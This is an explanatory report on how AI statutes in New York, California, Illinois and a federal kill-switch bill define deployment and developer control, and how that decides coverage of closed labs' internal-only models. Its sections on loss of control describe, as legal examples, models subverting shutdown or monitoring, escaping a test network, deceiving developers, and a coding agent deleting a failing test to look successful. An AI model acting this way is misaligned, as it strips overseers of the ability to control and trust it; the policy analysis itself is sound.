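# Developer control in AI law: how definitions and implementing rules decide whether a statute reaches closed labs

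## What a closed lab is and how a statute becomes a duty

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The duties are fairly similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found four duties in all nine: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. The laws differ in who owes these duties and for which models.

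An AI law's scope often depends on developer control, which is a company's power over a model it has built. The company may have trained the model, hold the only copy, run it for customers or use it in its own work, and laws differ on which of these counts. The differences matter most for closed labs, which are developers that do not publish their model weights.

### Weights, and three ways to hold them

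A model's weights are numbers set by training, and a large model has billions of them. Each weight scales the signal passing from one simple unit of the model to another, and together the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run a copy of the model or train it further for another purpose.

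Some developers publish their model's weights, making it an open-weight model. CNN's *Open vs. closed* explained in August 2026 that anyone can download such a model, adapt it and build a product on it without paying the company that made it. Most of the popular ones come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

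Other developers keep the file and sell access to the model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are hosted models. The customer sends a request to a server run by the developer or a partner and gets back only the answer. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the service off.

A developer can also keep the file and offer the model only to its own staff, who use it to write code, analyse data or help design the next model. This is an internal-only model, and researchers call the practice internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper separates this from development, when people are still building the tool and nobody yet relies on it for work.

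"Closed" covers both hosted and internal-only models, though popular usage tends to leave out the second kind. CNN describes a closed model as one that people can use but cannot install or customise, which fits ChatGPT but not a model that no customer has ever seen. Policy meant for closed labs can also miss their internal-only models. The White House framework that CNN was reporting on sets up a voluntary government review of the most powerful closed models and leaves out open ones. But the review takes place before release, so a model that its developer never intends to release would seem to fall outside it.

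The categories describe models, and one company can have models in several of them at once. Some models are also near the border between categories. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a model that its staff used heavily and that only certain customers could try, in a limited research preview. It counts as hosted because some outsiders used it, but a law covering models "available to the public" might well not apply to it.

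### Why the internal-only case matters now

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies developing them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an example, an unreleased model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no current plans to release it. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report called Model 2 "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest named model, but said that it was not a jump of the size seen earlier in the year. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

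Three months later the reported gap was much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal tests. They said people at the two labs were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. The sources are anonymous, but part of their claim is visible from outside the labs. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with a version of Claude that the company had not released, settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make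 it safe," bears more directly on the legal problem.

If that is right, a law whose duties begin at release would still cover the products but miss the strongest models, and this gap would grow as labs hold more back. Kwon and Casper give reasons to think the uncovered models are also riskier. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let these models change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal models also lack the users, outside researchers and competitors who notice when something goes wrong with a public product, which leaves only the company's own staff to catch problems.

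OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it paused access as a result. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A duty that begins at release would not yet have applied to those models.

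This doesn't prove that every law should cover internal use. Much of what a lab does with an unreleased model is research, and Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A legislature may leave internal use out on purpose, but it can also do so by accident through its choice of one verb.

### From the text to the filing

Different people take several steps between the passage of a statute and the day a company has to comply with it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a convenient example because most of the steps are already visible.

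The legislature starts with definitions, which set the outer limit of everything that follows and can be changed only by another vote. In New York, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that the fix was an amending act, signed in March 2026.

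Companies build their compliance documents around such definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, follows the compute thresholds in the law. If a legislature changed its threshold, OpenAI would have to apply that framework to a different set of models. It could leave its older Preparedness Framework unchanged, because that document sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and does not depend on the legal thresholds.

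Next, the statute may give an agency power to fill in details. The RAISE Act gives this power to DIGIT, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS). According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from an insurance-education publisher, the office may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". That wording allows rules but doesn't require them, so the office could go years without clarifying a vague term. Courts applying administrative law have the last word on how much such a grant allows.

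An agency that uses the power writes an implementing regulation, which has the force of law. The regulation can define a word that the legislature left undefined, and that definition can determine whether the statute covers a company. The agency must first take public comment. When DFS began to regulate buy-now-pay-later lenders in February 2026, it posted a draft and took early comments for about ten days. According to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*, it then had to publish a formal proposal in the State Register and allow another 60 days for public comment.

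Guidance is quicker to issue than a regulation, but weaker. An agency publishes its reading of the law in a letter, a set of guidelines or a page of answers, usually without a comment period, and can withdraw it just as easily. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, but a company that does so risks having to defend its own reading of the statute later. Agencies sometimes begin with guidance and later replace it with binding rules. For example, DFS addressed issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, in a 2022 industry letter. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, DFS released a draft regulation in June 2026 that would replace the letter with formal capital requirements and other binding terms, and give existing issuers 12 months to comply.

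In the European Union, a developer of general-purpose models may sign a voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Refusing to sign is likely to mean more work. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the European Commission expects a company that doesn't sign to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

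The design of the filing form then determines what the regulator will see. New York has opened an online portal where large developers must register and file a disclosure statement. They must also submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter, though the statute lets a developer agree on another reasonable schedule with the office. Kwon and Casper point out that registration identifies the developers but not the internal systems they run, and that a summary does not include the test data behind it. Under the same statute, the office would learn much more from a form with a line for every model in use than from one with a line for every company.

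The last step is enforcement. New York's Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, may seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A separate provision allows $1,000 a day for certain failures to file. Enforcers choose which cases to bring, and a reading of the law that nobody enforces has little practical effect. They can also leave companies unsure of what to expect. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state may act against developers that do not register, and that a spokesperson declined to explain how. If a company contests a case in court, a judge decides what the disputed word means, perhaps years after the company had to decide whether to file.

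### One statute, three meanings of "deploy"

An invented law shows how much one of these steps can matter. Suppose a legislature provides that "any developer who deploys a powerful model shall first file a safety report." Everyone agrees on which models are powerful, but the legislature has not defined "deploys" and has told an agency to do so.

Three companies have such models. Alder publishes its weights. Birch sells access to a hosted model and keeps a stronger one for its own engineers. Cedar sells no AI at all and uses its model in-house, to run its business and to build the model's successor. The agency is considering three rules:

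- Rule A: to deploy a model is to give a copy of its weights to anyone outside the company.
- Rule B: to deploy a model is to let anyone outside the company use it, with or without the weights.
- Rule C: to deploy a model is to put it to use or let others use it, and the developer's own operations count as use.

| Model | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's published model | Report | Report | Report |
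| Birch's hosted model | No report | Report | Report |
| Birch's stronger in-house model | No report | No report | Report |
| Cedar's in-house model | No report | No report | Report |

Under the same statute, Rule A covers one company, Rule B covers two and Rule C covers all three. Rule A misses closed labs entirely. Rule B covers Birch but not its most capable model. Because Birch appears on the list of covered developers and files its report, a reader of that list could easily miss this gap.

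The rules also differ in how a company could avoid them. Alder could avoid Rule A by hosting its next model instead of offering it for download. Birch could avoid Rule B only by giving up its customers, which is expensive, although the debate that Mills describes suggests that a lab might withhold its best model for reasons of its own. Rule C is almost impossible to avoid, but it is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide when testing ends and use begins. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can pass from experiment to everyday reliance without any single moment that anyone would call deployment, so the agency would soon need a second definition to separate testing from use.

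Ordinary usage does not settle the choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate sections on "internal deployment" and "external deployment", so Rule C may sound like ordinary usage to the people who build these systems. California and New York define deployment roughly as Rule B does and cover internal use in separate provisions. The European Union's AI Act, which uses the phrase "for own use" in one definition, is closer to Rule C, though *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's application to in-house models as an open question.

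Unlike the agency in the invented case, which could decide freely, a real agency has to work within the wording of its statute, and some legislatures leave it very little to decide. For any actual law, then, we need to ask which facts about a developer's control over its model bring the developer under the law, and who decides which facts count.

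## Four things "control" means in AI statutes

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the word "control" in three of its sixteen definitions but never defines it. In one place it means a company's power over another company. Elsewhere it has a largely unrelated meaning, a developer's power over a model, which the model might escape.

Two more meanings come from bills. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, tied some duties to the copies of a model that its developer held. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, concerns the power to stop a running model. The bill calls this "technical capability", but most people would call it control of a machine.

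### Control of a company

New York's RAISE Act defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, and "person" includes companies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause. A 13 July 2026 draft of the federal Kill Switch bill, which its sponsors introduced ten days later, has a close variant. Neither the RAISE Act nor the Kill Switch draft defines when one company controls another.

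The affiliate clause can determine whether a developer meets New York's $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose Hazel Labs trains frontier models and earned $30 million last year from research contracts. Its sister company, Hazel Services, earned $900 million selling access to the models, and Hazel Holdings owns all of both. Hazel Services isn't a frontier developer because it trained no models, and Hazel Labs' own revenue is below the threshold. Without the affiliate clause, the group would therefore contain no large frontier developer. But because the two companies are under common control, the clause combines their revenues, and the $930 million total makes Hazel Labs a large frontier developer.

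If Hazel Labs did not count as a large developer, it would still have to issue a basic transparency report whenever it deployed a frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents. It would not have to publish a safety framework, register with the state or submit summaries of the risks from internal use. The clause that lets the Attorney General seek penalties also mentions only large developers. For a model used only internally, which New York does not treat as deployed, incident reporting would be nearly the only duty left.

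Common ownership makes this an easy case. In harder cases, the missing definition of control would probably come from Rule 405, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote for the laws on selling shares. Securities Lawyer 101's *What Is a Control Person?* quotes the rule's definitions of "affiliate" and "control". The affiliate clause matches the state AI laws almost word for word, including the phrase "one or more intermediaries", so the drafters very probably took it from the rule or from one of the many statutes that had already borrowed it. The rule defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through voting shares, a contract "or otherwise".

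Congress deliberately left "control" undefined. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster 2026), a study by a judge of Delaware's business court, quotes the House report on the Securities Act of 1933, which rejected a formula of 51 percent of the votes so that the law would apply "wherever the fact of control actually exists". The SEC used several definitions on its forms before it settled in 1948 on a uniform one, whose substance has not changed since. A court applying it looks at who holds the shares, who appoints the executives, what the contracts allow and how the two companies have dealt with each other. In close cases, lawyers can't know beforehand whether a court will find control.

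In a variation on this example, Hazel Holdings still owns all of Hazel Services but only 30% of Hazel Labs, and hundreds of employees and small investors hold the rest. A funding agreement lets Holdings choose the lab's chief executive and approve its budget. Under Rule 405 this is probably control, since the power can rest on a contract, so Hazel Labs would still be large. Under a test that required a majority of the votes, it would be a $30 million company with few duties. Other definitions that Laster describes would also give different results. A 2025 Delaware statute requires a "controlling stockholder" to have at least one third of the voting power, which is more than Holdings has, while a California rule on securities brokers treats 10% as enough.

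There are good reasons to expect New York to follow the SEC's definition of control. According to Laster, the state's securities regulations already do. DFS's own rules are more relevant, because DFS will implement the RAISE Act. Its *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* define control of an affiliate in nearly the same words as Rule 405, though they mention only ownership of stock "or otherwise" and leave out contracts.

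A lab that wanted to stay below the threshold could still argue that Laster's survey doesn't apply to New York's affiliate clause. The survey covers laws that use control to find who really makes the decisions. It deliberately leaves out laws with other purposes, such as federal tax law, which uses a fixed 80% test to decide which companies may file a joint return. New York's clause measures how big a group is, which is arguably closer to the tax question. The argument looks weak, because a company could then escape the threshold by moving its sales into a firm it runs by contract. But the Act has not yet taken effect, and no court has ruled on it.

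An agency could also define control more broadly than the SEC does. The federal rule on foreign investment, *§ 800.208 Control*, covers the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone has exercised it. An investor with a say over a few major decisions but not daily management would fit that wording more easily than the wording of the SEC's Rule 405.

Whichever test applies, the state may have trouble learning the relevant facts. New York's disclosure statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held large developer. That would reveal Holdings' 30% stake but not the funding agreement, unless the office uses its power to ask for more. A lab that has decided it isn't large will not file the statement. National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording their affiliates' revenue, so someone would at least have to make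 the judgement and sign it.

### Control of the weights

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". A derivative is a modified version, such as one that someone has trained further. The problem was that "a person" could be anyone, so the definition was not limited to computers the developer controlled.

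That alarmed companies that publish their weights. In an open letter reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected that a company has little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. If the duty extended to those copies, no open-weight developer could comply, hence the fear described in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that only closed models could meet the requirement.

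Senator Scott Wiener narrowed his bill, SB 1047, in June 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* goes through the changes line by line. The new text replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster, meaning a large group of linked machines. It counted computers "remotely provided by agreement", so a developer could not avoid the duty by renting servers. It also excluded models that people had obtained under a licence open to anyone, which is how developers normally publish weights. Mowshowitz thought the bill had meant this all along.

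In the shorter final version, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping all covered models and derivatives controlled by the developer. The California Legislature applied the same limit to incident reports, requiring them for the model itself and for any derivative "controlled by the developer". According to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), the duty to guard against theft and unsafe modification also covered derivatives in the developer's control.

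Even this wording leaves open whether a developer can control a copy it doesn't possess. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener explained the wording as covering models currently in the developer's possession. But suppose a lab gives a bank a copy of its weights under a negotiated contract and keeps the right to have the copy deleted. The lab still has some control over that copy, even though the bank possesses it. The June text had excluded only licences that were open to everybody and not separately negotiated, which suggests that a copy like the bank's could have counted.

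Opposition continued after the narrowing because critics also objected to holding developers responsible for harm, which an amendment about shutting down one's own copies could not address. Mozilla (2024) argued in August that a general-purpose tool such as an open model can't control what its users do, just as a word processor can't stop someone from typing a ransom note. House Science Committee Democrats warned Wiener in a letter that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control", but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the draft did not require them to keep that ability.

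A test based on the weights covers closed labs about as broadly as any test can, because a closed lab holds every authorised copy or knows who does. This is true whether the model is hosted or used only internally, so release is irrelevant. A company that publishes its weights, by contrast, would have kept a duty only for the copies on its own machines. A duty to recall the published copies would have been a ban on publishing, though someone mainly worried about dangerous models spreading might find it backwards to exempt the copies that nobody can recall.

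New York's RAISE Act treats model weights as something to protect and does not use possession of them to decide who is covered. A large developer's framework must describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. If someone steals a copy of the weights, the lab still has its own copy but cannot control the stolen one. The Act counts the theft as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a lab could lose its best model to a foreign government and, if nobody was hurt, have nothing to report under that clause.

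### Control of operation

Control can also mean a developer's practical ability to restrict its model or shut it down. The Kill Switch draft, which covers this in the most detail, would require covered companies to maintain the technical capability to stop inference (the process by which a model turns inputs into outputs), cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, "disabling or restricting a capability" and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say developers must be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [their systems] down".

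Because the capability has to be technical, a contractual promise to stop using a model would not be enough. A lab that licensed its weights to a bank may have the right to demand that the bank stop using them, but if the bank ignores the demand, the lab can sue but cannot shut the model down itself. Conversely, a cloud company that rents servers to a lab can shut down a model that it did not build and has no right to inspect.

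New York's RAISE Act places no duties on that cloud company. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that businesses that only host, license or deploy other people's models are not frontier developers under the act, however much practical power they have. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The RAISE Act does not require a shutdown mechanism, though Governor Hochul is considering one. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that the state was looking at emergency switches to isolate or turn off a model acting out of control.

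A closed lab usually has strong control of operation. It can revoke a customer's access in seconds and stop an internal-only model without disturbing any customer. A shutdown law may still not cover the internal model, because the Kill Switch draft applies only to companies that make the technology available to third parties.

Even a developer that can shut down a model may do harm by using that power, for example if a hospital system or a power company has built the model into its work. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the federal draft has the Secretary weigh the same risk. That risk is presumably why the draft includes backups and earlier versions alongside the blunter measures.

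### Control of behaviour

In the remaining sense, control means that the model does what people intend. In New York, a catastrophic risk can arise from a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definitions in California and Illinois are virtually identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York also lists "loss of control" among its critical safety incidents, again without defining it. The Kill Switch draft defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", for example by altering its safety restrictions, subverting a shutdown mechanism or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

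| Provision | What the model does | Harm required | Exclusion for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, catastrophic risk | Evades the control of its developer or user | A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None |
| New York, loss-of-control incident | Undefined | Death or bodily injury | None |
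| New York, deception incident | Deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No injury, but the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour |
| Kill Switch draft, loss-of-control scenario | Pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | None | Red-teaming and other structured testing |

New York's version is narrow because it requires harm. If a model escaped its developer's supervision for a week and nobody was hurt, the loss-of-control clause would not apply. The federal version has no such requirement, and its examples only illustrate the definition. Read literally, it might cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear to pass, since its operator did not intend that goal. It also depends on identifying a model's goal, which investigators would usually have to infer from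 its actions. A regulator would probably rely on the examples, which describe things that can be checked in a log.

The two laws also differ in what testing they exclude from reporting. Labs deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and requiring a report each time they succeed would make little sense. New York's exclusion applies only to deception, which counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The federal draft excludes red-teaming, which it defines as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it does not define.

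Suppose a lab sets its model a hacking exercise in a sealed test network, and the model escapes and breaks into another company's computers. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $5 million. In New York, the loss-of-control clause does not apply because there is no injury. The deception clause might, if the model also misled the lab to get past its monitoring and the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The lab could not easily rely on the testing exclusion, because it designed the exercise to measure hacking, not deception. Under the federal draft, the lack of injury is irrelevant, and the outcome depends on whether the break-in happened "outside of" structured testing. The better reading is surely that the test ended when the model left the sealed network. But the lab could argue that the test was still under way, because the words "controlled environment" appear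 only in the definition of red-teaming.

The phrase "developer or user" also causes a problem when the two want different things. If a criminal tricks a hosted model into ignoring its safety rules, the model follows its user's instructions but not its developer's, and because of the "or", that could count as evading control. The user of an internal-only model is normally an employee, so this conflict mostly disappears unless the employee misuses the model.

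### Having one kind of control and lacking another

Hazel Holdings controls the company that trained the model, but its own staff may have no copy of the weights and no way to switch the model off. The cloud company can switch it off but has no say in how the lab is run. An open-weight developer can stop its own hosted service while thousands of other copies keep running. A closed lab can own itself, hold the only copy and have a working switch while an agent inside its systems covertly disables the monitoring. That lab has lost control of the model's behaviour and may not know it. If the agent then disables the switch, the lab also loses control of the model's operation.

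A statute can use control of a company, of a model's weights or of its operation to decide whom it covers, because lawyers and engineers can establish the facts before anything goes wrong. Lawyers can read the shareholder agreements, and engineers can find out where the weights are stored and test whether the developer can shut the model down. Control of behaviour is unsuitable for deciding coverage, because a statute that covered only developers whose models did as intended would stop covering a lab when its model escaped control. The AI laws therefore use control in this sense to describe the harm that developers must assess, try to prevent and report.

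An agency would have trouble defining "control" once for the whole RAISE Act. Courts often start by presuming that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, but the SEC's definition doesn't fit a model. It concerns power over "management and policies", and a model has neither, so it could never evade control in that sense. A definition based on holding the weights would also fail, because a model that misbehaved on the lab's own servers would never have left the lab's control. DFS has already used a simple fix in its cybersecurity rule, which defines control only "for purposes of this subdivision", the one that defines an affiliate.

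## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois share most of their statutory wording on frontier models. California's law came first. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it has applied since January 2026. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces it in full as *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally differed, but an amending act, S8828, replaced its text with a version that Davis Wright Tremaine describe as aligned with California's. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring annual outside audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

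None of the three state laws makes developer control a condition of coverage. They cover whoever trains the model, but each duty also depends on something else, such as revenue, release or use. An internal-only model is therefore subject to only some of the duties.

### Coverage starts with training

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York also count computing power that the company "intends to use", so their laws cover a lab from the first day of a large enough training run, months before it has anything to release. Illinois dropped the words about intent but kept "initiates the training of", which probably has the same effect. However, a lab partway through a run could argue a little more easily that the Illinois law doesn't cover it yet.

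The count includes later training. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to turn it into an in-house coding agent. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, though neither stage does alone.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" of models are currently this large and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The real number may be higher, since outsiders can't count models that labs haven't announced.

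Most of the other duties depend on whether the developer is "large", which means that it passes a $500 million revenue threshold. The revenue can come from any source, so Cedar, the invented company that sells no AI and runs its model in-house, would be a large frontier developer if it earned enough from groceries. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the RAISE Act as requiring incident reports for "both big and small models", but every frontier model is big, and the laws distinguish between companies by size, not between models.

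None of this depends on whether a model is released, but location matters in New York. Section 1425 of S8828, as the New York State Senate published it, limits the whole act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The test applies to each model separately. Crowell & Moring read all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which would include every major lab. That is surely right for hosted models, but an internal-only model has no outside users. If a lab trains one in Texas and only its San Francisco staff use it, New York's duties may not apply to that model, even though the lab's hosted product brings the company under the act. The duties probably would apply if a few engineers used the model from an office in Manhattan. SB 53 has no such location clause, and SB 315 has one only for registration.

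### The public report waits for deployment

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the developer's website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

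Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a lab does not have to publish this report for a model that stays in-house. The report is the only public document that any of the three acts ties to a particular model. These laws therefore do not require a lab that keeps its strongest model to itself to tell the public that the model exists.

All three states' definitions of "deploy" exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois's SB 315 adds "researching" it. If a lab gave a university group access to an unreleased model to study how such models work, this would clearly not be deployment in Illinois. In California or New York, the lab would have to present the same work as development or evaluation. If the group used the model to do mathematics, the exclusion would not seem to apply in any of the three states, because the group would be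 researching mathematics rather than the model.

None of the acts defines "third party", which matters for corporate groups. Suppose Hazel Labs lets its sister company, Hazel Services, use a new model to manage accounts and customer records. The affiliate clause combines the two companies' revenues but doesn't settle whether Hazel Services is a third party. If it is, Hazel Labs has deployed the model and must publish a report. Otherwise, a conglomerate could use the model throughout its business without publishing anything about it.

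### What large developers owe for internal use

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that applies to its frontier models, with no exception for unreleased ones. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of any decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

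That last requirement is the closest thing in these laws to a release gate for in-house models, but the lab has a lot of say over when it applies, because no act defines "extensively". A week's trial by twenty researchers would probably not count, whereas using a model to write most of the company's code surely would. A lab can draw the line in its own framework, but it has some reason to keep the wording vague, because it must then comply with what it wrote or risk a penalty.

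The statutes also leave unclear how much a framework must contain. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the act as requiring the framework to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but the act requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" assessing that risk. Illinois uses the same verb, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical. They cover the same topics, but a lab that gave internal use one bland paragraph would have a better defence in California than in New York. Illinois's framework duty starts only on 1 January 2028, but the delay will hardly matter to labs that have already published a framework for California.

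Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. For an internal-only model, these summaries are the only regular information that a regulator receives. The word "any" weakens the requirement. Read literally, it covers only assessments the lab has made, so a lab that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to send. The pressure to make assessments comes from the developer's own framework, which therefore largely determines what regulators see. A lab whose framework promises a new assessment for each major in-house model will owe a summary of each, while a lab that promises one general review a year might send the state a single summary a year.

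In California, a developer can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to the change.

The states also differ in what their offices may do with a summary. New York's office may share it with other government bodies and must consider sending it to the Attorney General. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, so officials there have no express power under the acts to pass a summary on, even if it is alarming. All three states intend to exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption contains what looks like a copying error, since it covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the section that contains the duty. A court would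 probably read New York's clause as the legislature intended, but a journalist's lawyer might argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries.

### Registration and audits

Unlike California, New York and Illinois require registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state, in whole or in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. A lab that only uses its model internally still needs a statement, because it develops the model during training and operates it when staff use it.

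The statement gives the company's names, its offices in the state, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Neither statute requires a list of models. A developer must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. Both states publish the names of the developers that have filed and divide the cost of running the scheme among those developers.

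In both states the $1,000-a-day penalty for not filing comes to $365,000 over a year, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. But the Attorney General's much larger penalties apply when a large developer fails to transmit a document that the act requires, and a disclosure statement seems to be one. The daily penalty also has a drafting problem, because it applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither state defines. Presumably it means a large developer's frontier model.

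Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which contains the framework duty, the transparency reports, the quarterly internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The audit therefore covers internal use even if the company has never released a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more narrowly, as one of the act's "framework requirements".

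The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. No other provision in the three acts entitles an outsider to check a developer's public account of its in-house models against unpublished material. The developer may insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor doesn't have to test any model. If a framework sets weak rules for internal use and the developer follows them, the audit should find no violations.

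One clause suggests that the drafters were thinking of released products. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". That period is clear for a lab with a hosted product, but a large developer whose only frontier model is internal could argue that it has no retention duty. Five years from the date of the report would be a more sensible reading. The duty matters to officials because the developer sends them a redacted version.

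### Duties that apply to every frontier developer

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue and whether or not they have deployed the model. Each state's reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. The narrow definition of an incident is the main limit on this duty, since most of its branches require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

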